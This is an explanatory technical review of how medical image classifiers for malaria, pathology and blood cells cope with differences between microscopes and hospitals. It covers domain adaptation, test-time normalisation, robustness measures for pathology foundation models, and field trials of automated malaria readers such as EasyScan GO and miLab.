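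### From an expensive microscope to a cheap one

Sultani and colleagues took malaria images under a $3,000 microscope and a $160 one, which allows a direct test of adaptation to poorer optics. Detectors are trained on labelled images from the expensive microscope and unlabelled images from the cheap one, then tested on other images from the cheap one.

Sultani and colleagues first tried three existing methods for adapting object detectors, which align the features of the two sets of images in different ways. At 1000×, one raised the mAP from 17.1 to 24.8, while the other two scored 15.5 and 17.6. At 400×, all three scored about 5 points lower than the unadapted detector.

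Their own method has two stages. First, a network called CycleGAN redraws each image from the expensive microscope in the style of the cheap one. The parasites stay in the same places, so the expert's labels still apply and the detector can train on the labelled imitations. The team photographed every region under both microscopes, so the second stage can train the detector to produce similar features for an imitation and the real image of the same region from the cheap microscope, and different features for images of other regions. This stage also discourages the detector from detecting more likely objects in the imitation than in the real image.

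Dave, de Blegiers and colleagues (2024), in *CodaMal*, replaced the two stages with one. Their detector learns to find parasites in the labelled expensive images. At the same time, an adaptation loss makes the features of each expensive image, h, resemble those of the cheap image of the same region, l, more than those of cheap images of other regions:

−(1/N) Σᵢ log [ exp(s(hᵢ, lᵢ)/τ) / Σ_{j≠i} exp(s(hᵢ, lⱼ)/τ) ]

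Here N is the number of pairs in a batch, s is the cosine similarity between two sets of features, and τ controls how strongly the loss responds to small differences in similarity. The table compares the mAP of the methods on the cheap microscope.

| Method | Needs paired images? | 1000× | 400× |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | No | 17.1 | 26.7 |
| Best of three existing methods | No | 24.8 | 21.6 |
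| Imitation images only | No | 33.3 | 31.8 |
| Imitation images and paired losses | Yes | 37.5 | 33.8 |
| CodaMal without its adaptation loss | No | 49.7 | 40.5 |
| CodaMal | Yes | 53.6 | 48.7 |

CodaMal scored 16.1 points higher than the earlier method at 1000×, but 12.2 of those points remained when Dave and colleagues removed the adaptation loss, which meant training used no images from the cheap microscope. Most of the improvement at 1000× must therefore come from the newer detector and its training, which included random cropping, rescaling and blending of images. Dave and colleagues credit adapting the detector in a single stage, but their comparison doesn't support that at this magnification. Starting from a network pretrained on everyday photographs mattered more, since CodaMal scored only 43.1 when it started from random values. The adaptation loss helped more at 400×, where it added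 8.2 points.

Even with adaptation, the detector found only 45.7% of the marked parasites at 1000×, although 87.6% of its detections were correct. It would be most likely to miss an infection in a patient with few parasites. It takes 8.9 milliseconds per image on a standard graphics processor, compared with 184 for the earlier method, which makes it more practical for scanning many fields.

CodaMal needs paired images of the same field from two microscopes. The images from the cheap microscope need no labels, and the pairs can be slightly misaligned, but someone has to find every region again under the second microscope. A new clinic with only a cheap microscope can't do this. A manufacturer or reference laboratory could photograph pairs once for each microscope model and share them. Those pairs would account for differences in optics, but not for the clinic's own stain, lamp or phone.

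Imitation images are a more realistic option for such a clinic, because CycleGAN can learn from two unmatched collections. They also produced about four-fifths of Sultani's improvement at 1000×. But the two collections in that experiment showed the same regions of the same smears, so they differed almost only in optics. With smears from different patients, CycleGAN might also change cells in ways unrelated to the microscope, such as adding or removing parasites, which would make the transferred labels wrong.

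Researchers have also used adversarial training to adapt networks to images from cheap portable optics, for tasks such as grading embryos, measuring sperm and diagnosing malaria. They reported that unlabelled images from the new device were enough to adapt a network, even when the original training images were unavailable. This matters to a clinic that buys a finished model, because the model's developer may not be allowed to share patients' images.

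Labelling a few images may still be a better use of effort than any of these methods. Guillon's team got much of the benefit of local training data by using 20 to 200 labelled images from the new hospital.

### When only some training images have labels and the target is unseen

*Diverse Teaching and Label Propagation for Generic Semi-Supervised Medical Image Segmentation* (2025) defines semi-supervised domain generalisation as training on source images, only some of them labelled, without any information from the target. For example, one hospital might label 200 images, three others might contribute unlabelled ones, and the model would then have to work at a fifth hospital.

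Most recent medical work on this problem concerns segmentation. Song, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dual-supervised Asymmetric Co-training for Semi-supervised Medical Domain Generalization*, studied the case in which all the labels come from a single hospital. Their method, DAC, trains two networks with the same design but different starting values, and each learns from the other's pseudo-labels. The method has several safeguards against wrong ones:

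- Each network outlines the structure in an original image and in a recoloured copy. If V is the average squared difference between its two predictions, its pseudo-label gets a weight of e^(−V), so unstable predictions count for less.
- One network's features for a recoloured image must match the other's for the original. This gives the networks something to learn from even where no pseudo-label is reliable.
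- Each network also has a different extra task. One has to locate a patch pasted in from another image, and the other has to work out how far a patch has been rotated. This keeps the networks from becoming identical, in which case they would make the same mistakes and couldn't correct each other.

Song and colleagues measured performance with the Dice score, which is twice the overlap between the predicted and true areas divided by the sum of the two areas. A perfect match scores 100. The table compares DAC with EPL, an earlier method in which two networks also exchange pseudo-labels. Labels were available for 25% of the images in one dataset for polyps and 20% for the other tasks.

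| Structure to outline | EPL | DAC |
|---|---|---|
| Optic disc, in photographs of the retina | 90.1 | 90.7 |
| Optic cup, a smaller area inside the disc | 68.3 | 79.1 |
| Polyps, in images of the bowel | 76.0 | 78.9 |
| Grey matter of the spinal cord, in MRI scans | 74.6 | 82.5 |

Performance can depend heavily on which hospital supplies the labels, which the averages don't show. On spinal cord scans from centre D, EPL scored 89.6 with labels from centre B but only 30.9 with labels from centre A, while DAC scored 90.5 and 80.3 respectively. Two of the twelve combinations of labelled and target centre, both with labels from centre A, account for more than 80% of DAC's average lead. In most of the others, the two methods differed by less than 3 points. DAC therefore helped on this task mainly by preventing occasional severe failures, which is valuable because a developer with no labels from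 the target centre can't tell when such a failure has happened.

Song and colleagues also tested versions of DAC with parts removed, using one group of retinal images. With only the exchange of pseudo-labels, the average Dice score was 77.7. Adding the feature matching raised it to 80.7, adding the two extra tasks instead raised it to 81.5, and adding both raised it to 83.4. Giving both networks the same extra task produced slightly lower scores of 82.0 and 81.3. These results support the design, but the main comparisons are all with other methods that use unlabelled images, so they don't show how much those images improve on training with the labelled ones alone.

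Some of this should carry over to classification. A malaria classifier could give less weight to pseudo-labels that change when the program recolours a cell, and two networks could check each other in the same way. The strong dependence on the labelled hospital will probably carry over too, because it arises whenever pseudo-labels come from a model trained on one site's images.

Other parts of the method fit classification less well. A segmentation network predicts a label for every pixel, so a poor pseudo-label is often still correct for most pixels, while a classifier's pseudo-label for a cell is either right or wrong. DAC also assumes that the distribution of labels is the same at every hospital. That is reasonable for the optic disc, which nearly every eye has, but not for malaria, where the share of infected cells varies widely. The rotation task may teach a network little about blood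 cells, because a smear has no right way up.

### Recomputing normalisation statistics at the new site

The simplest form of test-time adaptation changes only how a network rescales its internal values. Many image networks contain batch normalisation layers, which adjust each feature a by

z = (a − μ) / σ

where μ and σ are the feature's mean and standard deviation. The network normally stores these two numbers during training and reuses them for every later image. Test-time batch normalisation recalculates them from the images awaiting diagnosis. It needs no labels and no further training.

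Suppose a feature averages 10 in infected cells and 0 in uninfected ones, with a standard deviation of 1 within each class. If half the training cells were infected, μ is 5 and σ is about 5.1. After normalisation, infected cells average about +1 and uninfected ones about −1, and the network classifies a cell as infected if its value is above 0. Then suppose a darker stain adds 5 to the feature in every cell. The table gives the average normalised values in different batches.

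| Batch of cells | With stored statistics | With recalculated statistics |
|---|---|---|
| Darker stain, half infected | Infected +2, uninfected 0 | Infected +1, uninfected −1 |
| Darker stain, none infected | Uninfected 0 | Uninfected 0 |
| Original stain, none infected | Uninfected −1 | Uninfected 0 |

In the first row, the stored statistics give uninfected cells an average value of 0, so about half of them are above the threshold and count as infected. Recalculation removes this effect of the stain completely. In the last row, all the cells come from a healthy patient, and recalculation introduces the same error. It centres their values on 0, so the network calls about half of them infected.

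Experiments show the same weakness. *Label Distribution Shift-Aware Prediction Refinement for Test-Time Adaptation* (2024) describes recalculation as effective against image corruption, but less effective or even harmful when class proportions also change. *Channel-Selective Normalization for Label-Shift Robust Test-Time Adaptation* (2024) calls some of the resulting failures catastrophic.

More images don't necessarily help. According to *Few-Shot Adaptation of Pre-Trained Networks for Domain Shift* (2022), the method needs large batches to estimate the statistics well, but each batch must also have the same class proportions as the training data. One test in *TTN* (2023) used photographs sorted by class, so most batches contained only one kind of object. Larger batches then gave higher error rates than small ones because their statistics were more likely to be extremely skewed.

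Several remedies limit how far the statistics can move. The channel-selective method recalculates only some features, because later layers of a network are more sensitive to class proportions and some features can be specific to one class. Its developers tested it on fatty liver diagnosis and on photographs. NOTE keeps a memory of recent images with equal numbers from each predicted class, which relies on the predictions being roughly right. It also adjusts the normalisation for each image separately, and *Label Shift Adapter for Test-Time Adaptation under Covariate and Label Shifts* (2023) describes this technique as very sensitive to its settings.

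Malaria is close to the worst case for plain recalculation. A program that processes one patient at a time will often have a batch with no infected cells, and even when patients are pooled, infected cells are far rarer than in a balanced training set such as the NIH cells. Their rarity suggests a different correction, though it would need testing. A developer could compare the average for all the red cells in a clinic's smears, nearly all of which are uninfected, with the average for the uninfected training cells alone. In the example above, the averages would be 5 and 0, and subtracting the difference would remove the effect of the darker stain. Even if 2% of the clinic's cells were infected, the estimate would be off by only 0.2.

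## Do models pretrained on images from many hospitals remove the problem?

Pretraining on images from many hospitals reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Studies from 2025 and 2026 found that every pathology foundation model they tested encoded which hospital a slide came from, though some encoded it much more strongly than others. Blood-cell classifiers built on pretrained models still lost much of their accuracy on images from other laboratories.

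### Learning features without diagnoses

A pathology foundation model learns from millions of unlabelled patches. Many recent ones use a technique called DINOv2, which trains two networks of the same design, a student and a teacher:

1. The program makes altered copies of a patch, for example by cropping or recolouring it, and hides parts of the student's copy.
2. Each network turns its copy into probabilities over a large set of categories that have no names.
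3. The student's parameters change to reduce −Σ t_k log s_k, where t_k and s_k are the teacher's and the student's probabilities for category k. The student must also match the teacher's output for the hidden parts.
4. The teacher's parameters move slightly towards the student's.

After pretraining, developers drop the categories and keep the features φ(x). Phikon, one of the smaller models, turns each patch into 768 numbers. A hospital can leave its 86 million parameters fixed and fit only a linear probe:

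p(tumour | x) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·φ(x) + b))

The probe has 769 adjustable numbers, so it needs far fewer labelled images than a whole network. An even simpler method gives each new patch the most common label among its nearest neighbours in feature space.

The pretraining images come from many laboratories, scanners and staining protocols, so according to *Domain-generalizable oral cancer classification*, the features should be less sensitive to such differences than those of a network trained on everyday photographs. Two studies give this some support. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Brittle*, Yajnik, Asif and Minhas (2026) compared twelve pathology models with ordinary convolutional networks under eleven simulated disturbances and on test images chosen to differ from the training images. The pathology models did better on both, although the largest weren't consistently better than mid-sized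 ones. In the sarcoma study *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation*, several foundation models performed fairly well on new stains and scanners, particularly when the training set included a few slides with varied staining.

However, like SwAV's clusters, these features can still reflect the stain. Both copies of a patch come from the same slide and share its stain, so features that describe the stain help the student match the teacher, unless the random colour changes are large enough to hide it. Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026) likewise note in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models* that self-supervised learning rewards features for any recurring structure, including technical artefacts.

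### Do similar features mean the same disease or the same hospital?

de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, tested ten models on 2,000 TCGA patches from five cancer types and five medical centres. For each patch, they found the 50 patches with the most similar features. Their robustness index is the number of neighbours with the same cancer type divided by the number from the same centre, summed over all patches. Only Virchow2 scored above 1, at 1.2. Phikon-v2 scored 0.74, and a simple classifier fitted on its features identified the centre with 99.3% accuracy but the cancer type with only 83.0%.

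They also examined the neighbours that led to wrong diagnoses, using the two cancers for which all five centres had supplied slides. If the centre had no influence, about 20% of these neighbours would come from the same centre as the misclassified patch. Among the closest of these neighbours in Phikon-v2's features, more than 95% did.

Kömen and colleagues, a group that includes de Jong, followed this with a larger benchmark, PathoROB, published in June 2026. It has about 100,000 patches from 34 medical centres, according to HealthCapital's *A benchmark for trustworthy clinical AI*. PathoROB also uses a robustness index, but defines it differently. It ignores neighbours that share both the tissue class and the hospital, or neither, because they don't show which of the two made the features similar. Suppose a tumour patch from hospital A has these five nearest neighbours, all from other slides:

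| Neighbour | Tissue | Hospital | Evidence that similarity follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tumour | A | Unclear |
| 2 | Tumour | A | Unclear |
| 3 | Normal | A | Hospital |
| 4 | Tumour | B | Disease |
| 5 | Normal | A | Hospital |

The index is the share of informative neighbours that match on disease rather than hospital, here 1 / (1 + 2) = 0.33. The earlier ratio would be 3 / 4 = 0.75, because three neighbours are tumours and four come from A. In practice, both versions add up the counts for all patches before dividing. PathoROB's index runs from 0 to 1, so its scores can't be compared with the earlier ones.

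*PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) reports PathoROB scores from 0.463 to 0.877 across 20 models. Models trained on more data tended to score higher (correlation 0.69). Even so, the hospital could be identified from every model's features with 88–98% accuracy.

A patch with only "unclear" neighbours doesn't count towards the index at all. Grisi and colleagues found that on the Camelyon patches, between 10% and 46% of patches counted, depending on the model, so the index compares models on different subsets of the data. They propose a margin that gives every patch a score:

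(d_hospital − d_disease) / (d_hospital + d_disease)

Here d_disease is the average distance to the five nearest patches from another hospital with the same tissue class, and d_hospital is the average distance to the five nearest patches from the same hospital with a different class. If d_disease is 0.3 and d_hospital is 0.2, the margin is −0.1 / 0.5 = −0.2, so the hospital has more influence than the disease. The table gives results for some of the models on Camelyon patches from two hospitals. The accuracies come from nearest-neighbour classifiers.

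| Model | Accuracy, tumour or normal | Accuracy, which hospital | PathoROB index | Median margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenBio-PathFM | 98.3% | 92.7% | 0.842 | 0.19 |
| Virchow2 | 98.8% | 95.7% | 0.806 | 0.20 |
| UNI2-h | 98.6% | 98.6% | 0.515 | 0.04 |
| UNI | 98.2% | 99.9% | 0.108 | −0.03 |
| Phikon-v2 | 95.4% | 99.9% | 0.019 | −0.21 |
| DINOv2-B (everyday photographs) | 91.9% | 91.2% | 0.561 | 0.05 |

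UNI recognises tumours almost as well as Virchow2 but has a far lower index, so good accuracy at familiar hospitals doesn't show that a model is robust. Pretraining on tissue can also make the hospital signal stronger. DINOv2-B, which was trained only on everyday photographs, recognised tumours less accurately than all 20 pathology models but had a higher index than 12 of them.

Averages also don't show how many patches have low margins, and even for Virchow2, 12.9% of patches had a margin of zero or less. For ranking models, though, neither the index nor the margin adds much to a direct test of how accurately the hospital can be identified from the features. That accuracy alone predicted both rankings, with correlations of about −0.95.

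### When the few labelled images link hospital and diagnosis

Features that encode the hospital do no harm if the classifier fitted on them ignores that information, but a classifier fitted on a small, unbalanced set of labels may use it. Suppose a model reduces each patch to two numbers. The first is 2 for tumour and 0 for normal tissue, and the second is 4 for hospital A and 0 for hospital B. A developer has labels for 9 tumour patches and 1 normal patch from A, and for 1 tumour patch and 9 normal patches from B. The classifier averages the features of each class and assigns a new patch to the class with the closer average.

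The average features are (2, 3.6) for tumour and (0, 0.4) for normal tissue. A normal patch from A has features (0, 4). Its squared distance is 4.16 from the tumour average and 12.96 from the normal one, so the classifier labels it as tumour. The same arithmetic leads it to label a tumour patch from B as normal. It classifies 18 of the 20 labelled patches correctly, but it would score 50% on a test set with equal numbers of tumour and normal patches from each hospital.

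The same errors occur even when only 7 of the 10 tumour patches come from A and 7 of the 10 normal ones from B, but not when both counts fall to 6. They also disappear, even with the original 9-to-1 imbalance, if the hospitals differ by 1 instead of 4 on the second number. This is why robustness measures compare the strength of the tumour and hospital signals instead of only checking whether the hospital signal is present. A logistic regression could avoid the errors here by using the first number alone, but real features rarely separate the classes so cleanly.

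HealthCapital describes a PathoROB example in which a classifier confidently labelled a clearly malignant patch as normal because the patch came from a hospital that the classifier had associated with healthy tissue.

Grisi and colleagues measured the effect with 400 prostate biopsies from two centres. They kept the total number of cancers and the number of biopsies from each centre fixed, but varied how strongly cancer was linked to centre, from not at all to completely. They then tested the classifiers on balanced sets from the same centres. Averaged over all strengths of the link, classifiers using features from the model MOOZY lost 6.5% of their above-chance accuracy, while those using features from Prov-GigaPath lost 24.5%.

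Among 20 models that work on patches, those with higher median margins also lost less accuracy in a similar test. The correlation was 0.88 on Camelyon but fell to 0.64 when the test patches came from other hospitals. A high margin therefore makes shortcut learning less likely, but it predicts accuracy at a new site less reliably.

### Removing the hospital signal

The simplest way to correct the features without changing the foundation model is to subtract each hospital's average features from those of each of its images. *With foundation-model features, aggregator complexity does not improve cross-hospital discrimination* (2026) tried this on stomach slides. A nearest-neighbour classifier's accuracy at identifying the hospital fell from 91.0% to 70.9%, compared with 52% for always guessing the largest hospital.

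Whitening, which also equalises how features vary together, lowered the figure to 57–59% but didn't improve diagnosis, so removing more of the hospital signal doesn't always help. Centring each slide separately was worse than no correction, probably because a slide's average features also contain information about its disease.

Kömen and colleagues combined stain normalisation with a statistical correction of the features. That reduced the errors caused by hospital differences but didn't eliminate them.

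The alternative is to retrain the model itself. Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026) did this for ten models, without labels, in *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*. They also tested each model on 63 Patho-Bench tasks, such as grading tumours and predicting mutations or survival, to check whether the models had lost useful information. The table gives results for five of the models.

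| Model | PathoROB index before | After | Patho-Bench score before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phikon | 0.476 | 0.630 | 53.3 | 55.0 |
| Phikon-v2 | 0.469 | 0.806 | 54.1 | 55.8 |
| Prov-GigaPath | 0.622 | 0.885 | 54.5 | 56.7 |
| Midnight-12k | 0.759 | 0.924 | 54.6 | 58.0 |
| Virchow2 | 0.858 | 0.918 | 55.4 | 56.8 |

The index rose for all ten models, from an average of 0.72 to 0.87. Before fine-tuning, Phikon-v2's features for Camelyon patches grouped by scanner, with three hospitals that used the same scanner in a single group. Afterwards, the features grouped mainly by whether the tissue was tumour or normal, even though the fine-tuning used no images from any of the five hospitals.

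The loss in accuracy was small. One model did slightly worse on a set of patch-level tasks and another on predicting gene activity, but all ten improved on Patho-Bench, by only 1.7 points on average. The paper's abstract reports a 43% improvement in performance, but that figure matches the average change in the models' summed ranks, not in their scores.

Waiv, the company that developed the technique, produced these results, and its paper doesn't describe the technique in detail. Filiot and colleagues acknowledge that the index doesn't directly measure accuracy on a particular task at a new hospital. The fine-tuning ran on a supercomputer, which few clinics could use, but Waiv has released the improved versions of Phikon-v2 and Midnight-12k.

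Filiot and colleagues argue that correcting features alone can't fully solve the problem. In plots of one model's features, a new scanner appeared to shift them all in mostly the same direction, which subtraction could undo. However, fine-tuning made the model better at matching images of the same tissue from different scanners, and the improvement began well before the final layer. Fine-tuning therefore changes more than the output, but this result isn't a direct comparison with feature correction.

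An option that takes less computation is to train a small add-on, called an adapter, and leave most of the model unchanged. Bøe, Kleppe and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Rank Adaptations for increased Generalization in Foundation Model features*, trained an adapter with strong augmentation and found fewer signs of dataset-specific information in the features. They say only that the features may be more robust across domains.

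### Blood cells

Koch, Wagner and colleagues (2024) introduced DinoBloom, which they describe as the first foundation model for single blood cells. They assembled 13 public datasets with more than 380,000 images, mostly of white blood cells, and pretrained on all but one, Acevedo. They started from DINOv2 networks trained on photographs and continued training them without labels for 45 minutes to 4 hours on eight GPUs.

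To test the features, they classified Acevedo's white cells into 11 types. When each cell received the label of its nearest neighbour, the largest DinoBloom had an F1 score of 89.1%, compared with 77.8% for the largest DINOv2 and 83.3% for Phikon. With a linear probe, its lead over DINOv2 shrank to 1.7 points (91.8% against 90.1%). The features therefore suit an unfamiliar laboratory, but the classifiers evidently used labelled cells from that laboratory, so the test doesn't show how well a classifier trained without them would work there.

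Sharma and Tapadiva (2026) ran that harder test in *Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?* They fitted linear probes on the Acevedo collection to recognise five types of white blood cell, then applied them unchanged to three other collections. The table gives F1 scores averaged over the five types.

| Features from | Acevedo | Matek | MLL23 | Raabin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
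| RedDino (red blood cells) | 0.994 | 0.544 | 0.704 | 0.450 |
| DinoBloom-L | 0.997 | 0.648 | 0.552 | 0.385 |
| DINOv2-B (photographs) | 0.991 | 0.595 | 0.650 | 0.444 |
| CLIP-L/14 (photographs with captions) | 0.986 | 0.557 | 0.568 | 0.290 |
| BiomedCLIP (biomedical images with captions) | 0.980 | 0.410 | 0.526 | 0.280 |
| No pretraining (ResNet-18) | 0.908 | 0.584 | 0.255 | 0.096 |

All 15 pretrained models scored at least 0.98 on Acevedo and at most 0.704 on the other datasets. Scores were lowest on Raabin, which includes smartphone photographs. Some of the drop may come from differences in how laboratories label cells, but pretraining didn't make the classifiers transfer well. It did help on MLL23 and Raabin, where every pretrained model beat the network without pretraining, but on Matek only 5 of the 15 did.

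Models specialised for blood had no consistent advantage either. The general-purpose DINOv2-B averaged 0.563 across the three outside collections, and the blood-specific RedDino averaged 0.566. DinoBloom-L, the best model on Acevedo, came tenth on MLL23, though it ranked somewhat higher with larger input images. Two of the DinoBloom models misclassified most MLL23 lymphocytes as neutrophils, another type of white cell.

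DinoBloom's pretraining data included all three outside collections, so a lack of exposure to their images can't explain its poor results on them. Pretraining on a laboratory's unlabelled images evidently doesn't guarantee that a classifier fitted on another laboratory's labels will work on those images.

The classifiers were also overconfident on the other collections, where the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.35, compared with 0.004 on Acevedo. Temperature scaling, which divides a classifier's scores by a constant to correct its confidence, reduced the gap only to 0.32 when Sharma and Tapadiva chose the constant using Acevedo. When they chose it using labels from the new collection, the gap fell to 0.07.

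Most of the measurable shift was again in the features' averages. Simulated stain changes didn't reproduce the failure, so colour alone probably doesn't explain it. Rescaling each batch of new cells and recentring it on its own average helped when the cell types were balanced, but lowered the F1 score by about 0.07 with the proportions found in real blood, where neutrophils dominate.

Sharma and Tapadiva's alternative predicts each cell's type, averages the features within each predicted type, and then gives those averages equal weight. Suppose a feature averages 10 in neutrophils and 0 in lymphocytes, and a new scanner adds 3 to both. In a batch of 90 neutrophils and 10 lymphocytes, the ordinary average is 12 and the balanced average is 8. Subtracting 8 puts neutrophils at +5 and lymphocytes at −5, as in balanced data from the original scanner, whereas subtracting 12 puts neutrophils at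 only +1.

This raised F1 by 0.059 on average and helped in all 18 combinations of collection and cell proportions, though not every model improved in each one. It recovered about 61% of the gain possible with the true cell types. They recommend batches of more than 32 cells.

The correction would need care with malaria. In a healthy patient's smear, any cells the program labels infected are false alarms, so giving them half the weight would distort the average. If the program labelled no cells infected, the correction would centre the healthy cells on zero, which is the same error that recalculating batch statistics causes.

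Neither study tested malaria smears. Koch and colleagues classified white cells and leukaemia subtypes. Sharma and Tapadiva used only white cells, even to test RedDino, which specialises in the red cells that malaria parasites infect. A malaria classifier has to find a parasite that occupies a small part of a red cell, so these scores can't predict its accuracy. They are still a good reason for a developer to test a classifier built on such features at another laboratory before relying on it.

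## How have automated malaria readers performed in clinics?

In trials on patients, automated malaria readers have usually found about nine in ten of the infections that an expert finds at the microscope. Their false-positive rate is much harder to predict. In one trial published in 2026, a device wrongly called 1% of uninfected patients positive. In an earlier trial, another device wrongly called nearly half of the negative slides positive at the worst sites. Most of these devices give one result per patient instead of one per cell.

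The figures also depend on the reference test. Expert microscopy is commonly used, but it misses infections with very few parasites. The polymerase chain reaction (PCR), which copies parasite DNA until there is enough to detect, finds many more of these. *Automated microscopy for malaria diagnosis in a reference laboratory in nonendemic settings* (Martín-Ramírez, Lanza-Suárez and colleagues, 2026) compared a device called miLab with both tests at Spain's malaria reference laboratory. Its sensitivity was 92.1% against microscopy and 62.8% against PCR. An expert microscopist's sensitivity against PCR was 62.1%, so most of miLab's shortfall probably comes from infections with too few parasites for either to detect.

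### EasyScan GO in eleven countries

EasyScan GO, which Delahunt helped develop, is an automated microscope that reads thick smears. Clinic staff still prepare and stain the smears by hand. The microscope photographs 144 fields through a 40× lens, picks out objects that might be parasites and uses a neural network to reject debris. It calls a slide positive if the number of remaining objects per white blood cell exceeds a fixed threshold, which allows for the expected false alarms.

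Das, Vongpromek and colleagues (2022) tested EasyScan GO on 2,250 slides from eleven countries in Africa, Asia and South America (*Field evaluation of the diagnostic performance of EasyScan GO*). The developers had used no images from these sites. The table also shows two trials of earlier versions of the device. The earliest version was called Autoscope, according to *Patient-level performance evaluation of a smartphone-based malaria diagnostic application*.

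| Trial | Reference test | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peru (earlier version) | PCR | 72% | 85% |
| Thailand and Indonesia, 2016–17 (earlier version) | Expert microscopy | 89% | 97% |
| Eleven countries, 2018–19 | Expert microscopy | 91.1% | 75.6% |
| Sites with better slides | Expert microscopy | 89.1% | 85.1% |
| Sites with poorer slides | Expert microscopy | 94.2% | 51.5% |

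The developers had chosen the threshold to give a specificity of 90% on images from sites that had supplied training slides. At the new sites, the device raised false alarms on 24% of negative slides instead of the expected 10%. The World Health Organization's standard 55-slide test for microscopists had not revealed this problem. *Performance of a fully‐automated system on a WHO malaria microscopy evaluation* reports that the same version of the software classified 94.3% of slides correctly on that test, which is expert level. In the field, it classified 82.3% correctly.

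Most of the excess came from poorly prepared slides, which contained far more parasite-like debris than the threshold allowed for. All the sites followed the same written procedure, using a measured drop of blood and freshly mixed Giemsa at a fixed acidity, yet about 30% of the slides came from sites where preparation was poorer. Expert microscopists could still read those slides accurately.

The device recognised parasites about equally well at the better and poorer sites. False alarms inflated the higher sensitivity at the poorer sites, as they did at one of Guillon's hospitals. The same correction lowers sensitivity to about 87% at the better sites and 89% at the poorer ones.

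Sensitivity depended much more on the number of parasites. It was 57% below 200 parasites per microlitre and at least 90% in every higher range. Das and colleagues suggest adjusting the threshold for each site as an interim measure. To do this, a clinic would need some local slides with known results.

### Malaria Screener and iMAGING

Malaria Screener is a cheaper system, an Android app for a phone attached to the eyepiece of an ordinary microscope with an adapter costing less than $100. The user moves the slide by hand and photographs each field. Yu, Yang and colleagues (*Malaria Screener*, 2020) tested its software by cross-validation on thick smears from 200 patients at the Chittagong hospital. Sensitivity was 90.8% and specificity 97.4% for individual objects that might be parasites, but 79.3% and 74.0% for patients, even though the training images came from the same hospital.

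The "patient-level" figures that Yu and colleagues give for thin smears are the per-cell results from Rajaraman's team, so they don't show what share of patients the app would diagnose correctly. A later field study tested the app on 189 patients near Khartoum and is one of the ten studies in the meta-analysis discussed below.

iMAGING, another of the ten, combines a neural network with a motorised microscope that a phone or computer controls. Its study covered 46 patients at a Spanish clinic for travellers and migrants. That is too few to establish how well it works. Even if half the patients had been infected and the system had found all 23, a device with a true sensitivity of 88% would produce the same result about 5% of the time.

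### Standardising the stain and the microscope

Making every site use the same stain, lens and camera can remove many of the differences between laboratories that an algorithm would otherwise have to handle. miLab, a machine from the Korean company Noul, standardises all three. The operator puts 5 microlitres of blood on a disposable cartridge, and the machine spreads it into a thin smear, fixes it and presses dye-filled gel patches against it. It then photographs about 200,000 red cells, and a neural network marks those that look infected. The test takes 15–25 minutes, including less than two minutes of work for the operator.

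The table compares its field results with the developer's preliminary figures. The 2021–22 results for Ethiopia and Ghana cover only *P. falciparum*, and their sensitivities exclude infections with 20 or fewer parasites per microlitre.

| Setting | People or samples | Sensitivity against PCR | Specificity against PCR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's preliminary data | Not stated | 93.75% | 95.65% |
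| Sudan, 2020, automatic result | 190 | 91.1% | 66.7% |
| Sudan, 2020, after operator review | 190 | 90.2% | 96.2% |
| Ethiopia, 2021–22 | 659 | 96.3% | 86.0% |
| Ghana, 2021 | 991 | 74.6% | 96.3% |
| Ghana, 2024–25 | 300 | 94.2% | 99.0% |
| Spain, 2021–24, after some operator review | 400 | 62.8% | 95.4% |

*Diagnostic accuracy of an automated microscope solution (miLab™) in detecting malaria parasites* (Abdel Hamid, Mohamed and colleagues, 2024) evaluated the machine at two rural health centres in Sudan. Its specificity before human review was 29 percentage points below the developer's figure. Operators then reviewed the cells it had marked and rejected 23 of the 26 false alarms, but they also rejected one real infection. Most of the false alarms were evidently objects that a trained person could recognise as harmless, but this review requires the skill that an automated reader is supposed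 to replace.

Ewnetu, Badu and colleagues (2024), in *A digital microscope for the diagnosis of Plasmodium falciparum and Plasmodium vivax*, tested the microscope in Ethiopia and Ghana with the same algorithm. Specificity differed by 10 percentage points between the two countries, which surprised them because the machine prevents variation in slide quality. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap, which is more than three times its standard error even though Ethiopia had only 164 uninfected patients, but they can't rule out mixed-up samples. If the gap is real, something other than the stain and optics differed, perhaps the patients' blood or how staff handled it.

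In all 23 of the Ethiopian false positives, the automated reader had flagged only one to five suspected parasites. Requiring at least six would have removed these errors, but it would also have missed most infections below 150 parasites per microlitre, since one parasite among 200,000 red cells corresponds to 25 per microlitre.

The best result comes from Addae, Awortwe-Quaicoe and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the diagnostic performance of miLab™ for detection of malaria parasites*. They enrolled patients at three health facilities in Ghana but ran the machine in a university laboratory, so the trial doesn't show how it would perform when clinic staff run it. The machine missed six infections. Several were very light, but one had 12,760 parasites per microlitre, which a reader should find easily. The sensitivity and specificity above 93% that Addae and colleagues cite from the Sudanese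 study are the developer's preliminary figures, which Abdel Hamid's team used to plan the study, not its results.

In Spain, 50 of the 400 samples (12.5%) gave an error or an incomplete result, and Martín-Ramírez and colleagues left them out of the accuracy figures. PCR found parasites in 44 of the 50. Counting those 44 as missed would lower sensitivity from 62.8% to 54.4%, although a clinic would probably repeat the test or use a microscope. An expert had to settle another 63 results that were marked "review needed". Transport may have caused some of the failures, since samples could be up to five days old and red cells had burst in at least seven of the failed samples.

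Standardising the hardware deals with uneven stain, smear thickness and focus, which caused most of EasyScan GO's false alarms, but it can't standardise the patients, the parasite species or the condition of the blood. Automated staining is also expensive and not widely used, according to Das and colleagues. Each miLab test needs a new cartridge, so testing stops if deliveries stop. At 20 minutes per test, one machine can handle about 24 patients in an eight-hour day. It weighs about 11 kg, and its battery lasts three to four hours, enough for roughly ten tests during a power cut.

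A less obvious drawback of a thin smear is that it contains less blood. miLab's 200,000 red cells come from 0.04 microlitres of blood, while EasyScan GO examines at least 0.125 microlitres in a thick smear. At 50 parasites per microlitre, the miLab sample contains two parasites on average and none in about 14% of cases. The smallest EasyScan GO sample contains about six on average and none in only 0.2% of cases, if no parasites wash off during staining.

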